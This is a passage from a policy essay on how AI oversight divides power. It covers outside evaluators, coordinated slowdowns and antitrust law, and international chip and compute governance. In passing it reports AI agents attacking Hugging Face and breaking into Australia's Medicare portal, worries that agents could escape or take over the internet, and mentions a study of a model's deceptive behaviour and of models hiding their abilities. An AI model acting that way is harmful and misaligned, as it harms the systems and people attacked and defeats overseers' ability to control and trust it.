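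### Public examiners and a FINRA for AI

Government institutes are the simplest way to keep evaluators from depending on developers for money. Taxpayers fund CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, so no developer can cut their budgets. But both have relied on agreements with developers for early access to models. A government may also keep its findings to itself, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

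Recruitment is another difficulty. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than Congress normally lets a civil servant earn. He therefore supports a private body that writes and enforces rules under government supervision, as FINRA does for American securities brokers.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body of this kind, funded mostly by industry. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would consult developers on the first tests, but should eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The body could also coordinate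 a slowdown.

This would give evaluators the power that METR lacks, since a failed test could stop a release. However, the essay says little about the board beyond promising independent experts and open-source representatives. It also doesn't say whether the body could publish a developer's results.

FINRA's history shows why the supervisor matters. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting many prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The dealers' self-regulatory body, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped this. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) censured that body and made it spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. According to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reforms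 after that case gave the public a majority on the board, and FINRA has now asked the SEC to let the industry have the majority again.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for such bodies, provided that public oversight comes first. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, is more critical. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote its view that there is "little evidence" that FINRA has policed brokers adequately, even with the SEC overseeing it.

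Thomas tries to answer this criticism in his design. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and a government supervisor could impose its own rule if the body failed to propose an adequate one. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the work, so no single developer could threaten the budget, though Google, which is both a supplier and a developer, would still pay a large part of the levy. He also argues that a private board could be more independent than an agency, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies but could not dismiss the board.

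That last argument is a good reply to people who fear government control, although the supervisor would still answer to the president. A reported Treasury plan would make the SEC the supervisor. The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulatory body but, as Thomas notes, cannot judge whether a model is dangerous in biology or computer security. The White House could start with a voluntary version, but without a law the body would have no binding rules to enforce.

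| Model | Access | Money | Publication | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | By agreement, unless a law requires it | Taxes | Officials decide | The government, if it has legal power |
| Auditor hired under Illinois Senate Bill 315 | Depends on the law and the contract | The developer | Depends on the law and the contract | The developer; the state if it finds a breach |
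| Verifier designated by California | Depends on the state's rules | Probably the developer | Depends on the state's rules | The state can discipline the verifier |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | No fee; free credits | Free, apart from narrow redactions | Nobody |
| Hassabis's standards body | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | Mostly industry | Not specified | The body, once its tests are compulsory |

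Of the five questions, evaluators mainly change the answer to who knows. Hassabis's body would also help define the danger by choosing the benchmarks, and it would eventually share the decision to release a model. None of the five models of outside evaluation changes who owns the companies. Hassabis would exempt start-ups below the frontier, so entry would become harder mainly for newcomers that reach the frontier and have to pass tests their rivals helped write.

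### Funders, friends and former colleagues

Some critics don't trust the evaluators under any of these rules. HotAir argues that outside auditors are separate from Anthropic legally but not in practice, because the same funders, friendships and movement connect them. Some of these ties are well documented.

When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano founded the center where METR began. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has also given Redwood Research more than $20 million. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, as Anthropic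 announced at the time.

People also move between these organisations. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined METR. Greenblatt led a 2024 study of deceptive behaviour in Claude that Redwood and Anthropic carried out together. According to the author notes in the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, two contributors have since joined Coefficient Giving, and another now works at the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

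None of this shows that Anthropic controls METR, which publicly rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's reports. But the ties might make evaluators harder on Anthropic's competitors than on Anthropic. OpenAI could fairly ask for investigators who have never worked with Anthropic, and the public could fairly ask for investigators whom OpenAI did not invite.

Ordinary commercial ties may be a greater danger to evaluators' independence. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, according to Infobae. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. If Accenture published a harsh report on Claude, it would be criticising a product that its consultants sell.

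Defenders of the evaluators reply that expertise is scarce. HotAir itself says that nobody outside a frontier developer knows enough to do the job. People who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities have usually worked at one of these companies or studied its models closely. If a law excluded everyone with a friend or former employer in the industry, the remaining evaluators might be independent but easy to fool.

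A legislature could deal with the most serious conflicts of interest without excluding so many people. It could bar evaluators from examining a company if they worked there in the past two years, hold shares in it, or belong to a firm that sells it other services. It could also require evaluators to disclose their funders, and require a second team with different funders to repeat the most important tests. ARI would restrict staff moves between examiners and developers and rotate the examiners periodically, though rotation will be difficult while only a few organisations can do the work.

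## Whether a coordinated slowdown would restrain the leaders or fix their lead

A developer that delays a model because outside evaluators found it dangerous may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't delay. Since the summer of 2026, many people at the leading developers have therefore called for pacing, a deliberate limit across companies on how fast frontier capabilities advance. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down together, neither has to fear the other, but the companies behind them may find it easier or harder to catch up, depending on how the limit works.

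### What the letter asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

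*Pacing the Frontier* by akrolsmir (2026), a copy of the open letter's first-day list, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August, Willison counted 1,324. Rough figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggest about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, but SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

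Accounts differ on whether the companies endorsed the letter. Nolan describes a statement by employees, while The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports official endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI. The company statements reproduced by Mowshowitz mostly support The Next Web's account. Anthropic wrote "We support this petition". OpenAI was less direct, but agreed that the world may one day need to pace AI and offered to help develop ways to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Google and Meta do not seem to have endorsed it as companies, and Mark Zuckerberg criticised rival laboratories for their "doom" on the day it appeared.

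The letter leaves open what speed is too fast, who would measure it, and who could order or end a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree about such questions. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, which would let the companies choose their own limit.

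### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also cited an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers had no models worth studying for such behaviour. Now that they have such models, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

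His plan has three steps, though he says the order can vary. First, developers accept embedded evaluators. Then developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The second step matters most for competition. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, companies could limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training runs they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. They could also set capability checkpoints, which a model must pass before its developer continues.

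Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that the first step binds the company making the promise, while the other two also bind its competitors. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) similarly observes that Anthropic had committed only to being watched. This was fair in September, but in November Anthropic also delayed training its next model without waiting for anyone else.

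Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is very different from slowing research, because a company could use the withheld model to extend its lead.

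Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition leads to recklessness, but did not want the industry to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Why one company can't slow down alone

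The Next Web quotes the response of Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, to the letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." Anthropic had already argued that a pause by one laboratory would only "change who the front-runner is". Altman similarly told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate, according to Devor in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*.

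Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they could agree to slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies A and B share a market worth 10 units. They get 5 each if they move at the same speed. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1.

The table shows what each company has left in two versions of this market. In the first, accidents cost each company 4 if both race, 3 if one does and 1 if neither does. In the second, there are no accidents, but a company spends 4 on research if it races and 1 if it doesn't.

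| | Accidents: A, B | Research costs: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A slows, B races | −2, 6 | 0, 5 |
| A races, B slows | 6, −2 | 5, 0 |
| Both slow | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Whether or not racing causes accidents, both companies race and end up with a payoff of 1, although an agreement would give them 4, so they have the same reason to sign one. If racing causes accidents, the agreement also protects the public, but otherwise it only saves the companies money and makes customers wait longer for better products. A judge therefore could not distinguish the safety agreement from the cartel by looking only at the companies' profits.

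The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that training costs push the companies into losses, and that a coordinated slowdown would let the leaders spend less without fear that hungrier competitors would overtake them.

If accidents did three times as much damage, a company whose competitor slowed down would get 2 by slowing down too and 0 by racing, so it would no longer want to cheat. It would still race if it expected its competitor to race, because it would lose 7 by racing and 8 by slowing down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar case in a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, where both sides want to pause but neither trusts the other to. Embedded evaluators could solve much of that problem by showing companies that their competitors had slowed down. In the original dilemma, companies would also need to face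 a penalty for cheating.

### How the limit decides who gains

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether he is right depends on the pacing rule. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of a follower, about the lead Mozilla estimated closed models had over open ones, and both gain 14 points a year on a capability index. The leader is then about 4.7 points ahead (14 × 4/12).

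| Limit | The gap | The follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at 4.7 points | Stays at 4 months |
| Both companies at half speed | Stays at 4.7 points | Grows to 8 months |
| Only the leader at half speed | Closes in 8 months | Disappears |
| Fixed ceiling at the leader's present level | Closes in 4 months | Disappears while the ceiling holds |
| Two-month safety check at that level, for each company | Narrows to 2.3 points, then returns to 4.7 | Returns to 4 months |

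Halving the speed of both the leader and the follower doubles the time the follower needs to match the leader's current model, even though the rule sounds fair. The leader can therefore charge a premium for twice as long. A fixed ceiling on capability shrinks the lead instead, because the follower catches up while the leader waits.

With a safety check, the leader stops first and the follower gains on it, but the follower later has to stop for the same check. If the follower could copy the leader's safety methods and pass in one month, it would end up only three months behind. Publishing those methods would therefore help competition as well as safety. Amodei's November proposals include a waiting period and blocking power, so they resemble the safety check and the ceiling more than the half-speed rule.

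Limits on computing power raise the same problem. If every company had to halve its computing power, OpenAI would still have almost three times as much as SpaceXAI. A flat cap of one million H100 equivalents would have constrained OpenAI at the end of 2025, but not SpaceXAI.

If a company outside the agreement started eight months (9.3 points) behind the leader and kept improving at 14 points a year while the leader slowed to seven, it would catch up in 16 months. The leader therefore has a commercial reason to want the limit to cover everyone. There is also a good safety reason, because a slowdown protects people much less if the most careless developer ignores it. A law could address both concerns by exempting newcomers until they approach the frontier.

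These calculations compare the lead with today's, but Amodei expects AI to speed up its own development, and the leader has the best AI to do that with. If this raised the leader's speed to 21 points a year while the follower stayed at 14, the gap would reach 11.7 points in a year, or ten months at the follower's speed. Under the half-speed rule, the gap would stay at 4.7 points, or eight months at the follower's halved speed. So the agreement could make the lag longer than it is today but shorter than it would be without the agreement.

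### What competitors may agree on now

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these outright, including price-fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a pacing agreement could look like a restriction on output, and that a safety justification is unlikely to save it if a court treats it as the kind it condemns outright.

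Safety arguments may carry little weight in antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the antitrust laws don't let an industry decide that competition itself is too dangerous.

A company may still admit evaluators or delay a model on its own. Competitors can probably also fund safety research together and warn each other about technical threats, provided each sets its own timetable. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this guidance doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or on release dates.

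By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been holding safety talks for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the companies didn't need an antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. But the talks seemed to be about safety cooperation, not a broad slowdown. Amodei wants a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

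Antitrust officials are sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. He is right that OpenAI can repair its own test environment without asking Google. But his argument doesn't address the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company knows it should wait but also knows it would fall behind if it waited alone.

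### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to exempt some cooperation from antitrust law. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against foreign companies that copy American models through distillation. But the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and also agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI to reduce certain dangers. These include weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such risks.

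OpenAI and Google could agree, for example, to postpone training a model that designs its own successor. They would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing which danger they had in mind and what they planned to restrict. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the action served another purpose.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the case for the bill. Its writers, who work with a group that advised the bill's sponsors, argue that company lawyers now block even useful conversations. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024, and getting an opinion from officials often takes months.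 New guidelines would help, but they would not prevent private lawsuits.

The writers think the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That seems too optimistic for agreements to delay, for four reasons.

1. The companies only have to notify the Justice Department. They can begin at once, without its approval, and the bill sets no end date.
2. The notices stay secret, so a customer or competitor may not know that there is an agreement to challenge.
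3. The bill expressly says that the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up a market. It has no such sentence about agreements to delay. An agreement made for commercial reasons would fail the purpose test anyway, but a sincere one could still give a leader months without competition.
4. If the companies prove their purpose, the attorney general can still stop them by showing that the agreement would increase the dangers from AI. Harm to competition alone apparently isn't enough.

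Representative Bob Latta had proposed an earlier version in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. In September Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

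### What supervision would have to do

American courts already have a test for whether competitors who regulate their own market with a state's permission are exempt from antitrust law. The state must clearly intend to displace competition, and officials must actively supervise the result. Practising dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board, which had ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the board because no independent official had supervised its decisions.

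Congress could require similar supervision for pacing. An agency would examine the evidence of danger, approve a specific limit for a fixed period, and hear from companies outside the agreement. It would publish the terms but withhold technical details that might help an attacker. In an emergency, companies could start pacing immediately and seek approval within days.

Official approval doesn't guarantee much by itself. The American Conservative compares pacing to the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which officials approved hundreds of codes that industries had largely written themselves, many of which restricted prices or output. It also says that railway cartels wanted public rates so that members could catch each other offering secret discounts. Evaluators could help a cartel of AI developers in the same way, by exposing members that break an agreement to restrict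 output. They should therefore report each company's training plans to the regulator and not to its competitors.

| Arrangement | Who defines the danger | Who decides | Who knows | Who owns | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Left open | Left open | Left open | No change | Not addressed |
| Agreement under the Banks–Schiff bill | Congress lists the dangers; the companies choose which to act on | The companies; the Justice Department can go to court | The companies and the Justice Department | No change | No protection for outsiders if the agreement meets the bill's tests |
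| Supervised agreement | Companies propose; an agency examines the evidence | The agency approves the limit and its duration | The agency and evaluators; the public sees the terms | No change | Outsiders can object before approval |

### Self-interest and its costs

Anthropic had plenty to gain from a slowdown that preserved its position. According to Infobae, it was seeking a $2 trillion valuation when it listed its shares. But Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, and its November delay makes this more believable. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points, a third of the lead in the example above. OpenAI also halted training and shelved a planned release, though after incidents that gave it legal and commercial reasons to stop.

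People who doubt the companies' motives and people who trust them should expect different behaviour.

| Question | If companies mainly want to protect their lead | If they mainly fear the danger | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which limit do they want? | One that slows everyone equally | One tied to the danger, even if competitors catch up | Amodei's proposed blocks would stop the leader first |
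| Do they slow down alone? | Only when it costs little | Sometimes at real cost | Several pauses, mostly after incidents |
| Whom do they let decide? | Themselves, or a weak regulator | A public body that can overrule them | Anthropic's October draft set a high bar; its November principles were stricter |
| What happens when a competitor gets close? | They abandon the limit | They still want a limit on everyone | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone in February, but now asks for a binding law |

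Neither motive explains everything. The October draft fits the first column better, and the November principles fit the second. The February decision could fit either, because a company that fears careless competitors may also refuse to let them take the lead. Support from several executives is weaker evidence than it seems because they may not support the same slowdown. A leader could favor a half-speed rule, while a follower could favor a ceiling. Better evidence would be Anthropic supporting a half-speed rule after falling behind, or accepting a ceiling that let Google catch up.

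## How oversight divides power between countries

If only American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would have time to catch up, so Amodei's plan ends with agreements between governments. Such agreements also divide power among countries. American export controls on chips limit who Nvidia can sell to, and they let officials in Washington decide whether a data centre in Nairobi gets the processors it ordered.

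For states, the five questions are which governments set the thresholds, which can stop a training run or a shipment of chips, which see the test results, where the chips and developers are, and whether a country without a frontier developer would be allowed to build one.

Countries start with very unequal access to AI computing power. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. He also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. All other countries share the remaining tenth.

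### Export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on the worldwide sale of advanced chips. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes three levels of access: trusted allies would get easy access, countries of concern almost none, and the rest a quota. The favoured group had 18 members, none in Africa or Latin America. The basic quota for each country in the middle group was about 50,000 H100 chips up to 2027, roughly 3% of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Global Voices' *The AI divide* (2025) describes the rule as favouring the Global North, which is broadly right, although the middle group also included Switzerland, Israel and Poland.

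Within four months, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think this was possible because officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, which left the threshold open to bargaining. Taking a share of the revenue doesn't make a chip safer, though officials could argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware.

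Countries in the middle gained little certainty from the change. They no longer faced a quota they had not negotiated, but their access now depended more on their relations with the White House. Since December 2025 the United States has also led Pax Silica, a coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes membership as conditional on geopolitical alignment.

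### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes four institutions to replace some of this discretion with common rules.

1. National regulators would require developers to report their largest training runs in advance, and might eventually have to approve them.
2. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards, check compliance and spread the benefits of AI. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.
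3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that comply with the agency's safeguards.
4. The United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

Most of the division of power between countries comes from the chips agreement. Belfield thinks it needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because their companies dominate the supply chain. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a country that lost access could not rely on its stockpile for long. The five could therefore write the rules without countries such as Brazil, which would have to follow them to get chips.

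Belfield concedes that critics may call this an unfair divide. One advantage is that a country could qualify by meeting a published standard instead of having to stay on good terms with Washington. The same safeguards would apply to American data centres. But he expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, so the standard might still reflect the allies' interests.

Even the allies would have limited power in the joint project. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and the allies to be "notified or consulted". They could object or leave, and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold its chip-making machines, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection. Belfield considers the project more legitimate than a private or purely American one because several democratic governments would take part, but voters in countries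 outside the project, such as Nigeria, don't elect any of those governments.

### The Global Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing any training run above a set amount of computing power. Chip-making countries would agree on production quotas, and an international council would classify buyers and limit how much each could buy. A registry would track the chips, which might also have built-in limits on their use. The proposal leaves open whether the council would belong to the G7, the OECD or the United Nations, a choice that could give a voice to seven governments, about 40 or 193.

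This plan treats leaders and followers more equally than Belfield's, because neither OpenAI nor a newcomer in Brazil could exceed the limit. But production quotas restrict only new chips, and the leaders already have most of the existing ones. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, of which the United States has 75, China 15 and other countries 10. If a quota allowed 10 more units and the other countries got them all, their share would rise only to 18%, and the United States would still have 68%. This advantage would fade as the existing chips became outdated, unless the leaders also got most of the new ones.

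Controls built into chips would create another kind of dependence. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a digital certificate. Whoever issued the certificates could switch off a data centre in another country.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the hardware treaty inspectors would need most is also the least mature. It cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. In the meantime, regulators rely on companies' own figures for computing power. Countries with frontier developers or spy satellites would therefore know much more about compliance than other countries.

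### The nuclear bargain

Both proposals borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament. That promise mattered most for the five recognised nuclear powers.

Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors the most successful model available, and note that 191 states have joined. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers all still have them. World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, mainly because of decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow.

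Countries that kept their side of the bargain have had no good way to enforce the other side. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, and in 2016 the court dismissed them without deciding whether the three had broken any duty to negotiate disarmament.

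The AI counterpart of disarmament would be a promise by the leading states to limit their own frontier training. The Pause Button includes such a promise, since its ceiling applies to everyone. Belfield's chips agreement offers access in return for safeguards but doesn't require the leading states to give up their lead.

Countries might also give up more through restraint in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons can still get electricity from a reactor, but one without advanced chips might fall behind in medicine, software and defence at once. Belfield limits this loss by covering only the most advanced AI chips, which he and his co-authors estimated at less than 1% of high-end chips.

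### Who takes part now

| Forum | Participants | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | States shared concerns; not binding |
| Network of government AI institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU at its first meeting | Joint testing and research |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | More than 80 countries | Sets wider access to computing power as an aim; not binding |
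| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (2026) | 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil and South Africa | Cooperation led by China |
| US-China dialogue (2026) | Two | Talks and a planned channel for incidents |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2026) | Open to all 193 members | Discussion |

The figures for New Delhi and the Chinese-led organisation come from *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from the South African Institute of International Affairs. Kenya was the only African country at the institutes' first meeting, and no Latin American country was a member. Participation in declarations has widened. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. India's summit was the first in the series in the Global South and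 drew 250,000 people, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good*.

The forums with the most members have the least power over chips and models. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel, with the United States against. The UN then held its first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July. The panel can give poorer countries better information, but it can't make OpenAI or DeepSeek answer its questions.

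In September the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, which promised to discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The governments did not settle when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

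In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, China specialist Paul Triolo said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Washington has no such general federal requirement, so it might have little to share except what companies volunteered. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid.

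### The view from outside the leading states

A channel between two governments helps a third government less. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australia got no prompt warning even though it is a close American ally and belongs to the network of AI institutes.

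Görgen objects that the developers gained authority over safety before anyone had settled how to contain their models, and that the rest of the world was absent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the White House Accord and have also been planning a private Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would define how companies report incidents. An attack that this body had exempted from reporting could harm a hospital in São Paulo, and the Brazilian government would have had no vote on the exemption.

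Outsiders may also disagree about which dangers matter. In *AI Regulation Paradigms and the Struggle over Control Rights*, Timcke defines "control rights" as the power to determine who shapes AI, for what purposes and for whose benefit. He notes that most of the Global South imports AI but has little influence over it. Gupta and Reddie point to imported surveillance systems used against dissidents in poorer countries. Such systems can fall far below a computing threshold for oversight.

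Some of these countries already rely on open weights. According to SAIIA's article, Malaysia built its national AI programme on a DeepSeek model and Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama. The US government cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models with its June order, but it can't switch off a model that Malaysia has already downloaded. A worldwide ban on open weights would therefore hurt Malaysia more than the United States.

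Downloaded models have limits too, because Chinese companies have begun to withhold their best systems and running the models still requires chips. Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity. Kenya suspended a data centre project in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity, so more chips alone would not have been enough. SAIIA's article recommends sharing computing power regionally, supporting small open-source models and bargaining collectively for better access.

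### The reply that a small agreement may be the only one that works

Supporters of a small agreement answer that few countries can build the technology, and those are the ones it has to include. Belfield estimates that international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies, and that six companies could supply enough information to start a chip registry. Many stages of the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for each of the controlled nuclear goods he examined. A treaty that needed agreement from 193 governments might come too late. The IAEA took about 13 years from its founding to agree on its model for broad inspections.

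Countries outside an agreement would also benefit from safer models. If the United States and China had prevented agents from escaping, Australia's health portal would have been safer whether or not Australia had signed an agreement.

This is a good reason to start with a small group of countries, but it leaves open which ones to include. Belfield's group can control most advanced chips but would probably leave out China, the second-largest holder of computing power. The US-China dialogue includes both leading countries but places no limits on them. DeepSeek trained a strong model on chips that complied with export controls, so a group without China might not be able to stop dangerous training there.

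Other countries also matter for enforcement, because smugglers can send chips through them. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At perhaps $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, far fewer than a leading developer needs. Smuggling on a small scale therefore wouldn't ruin an agreement, but large-scale smuggling could, and governments with no say in the rules would have less reason to stop it.

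| Arrangement | Who defines the danger | Who decides | Who knows | Who owns | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American export controls | Washington | Washington | Washington and exporters | No direct change | Countries that Washington approves |
| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | Members, probably American allies | Governments at home; chip exporters abroad | The agency and its members | No direct change | States that meet the safeguards |
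| Belfield's joint project | The partners | Mainly the US government | The partners | Partner states and companies | Perhaps nobody else, if it gets all the best chips |
| Compute Pause Button | An international council | The council and chip-making states | Inspectors and a registry | Leaders keep their existing chips | Nobody above the ceiling |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Each government at home | The two governments | No change | No change |
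| UN Global Dialogue | All members can contribute | Nobody | Everyone, through the scientific panel | No change | No change |

### Promises to share the benefits

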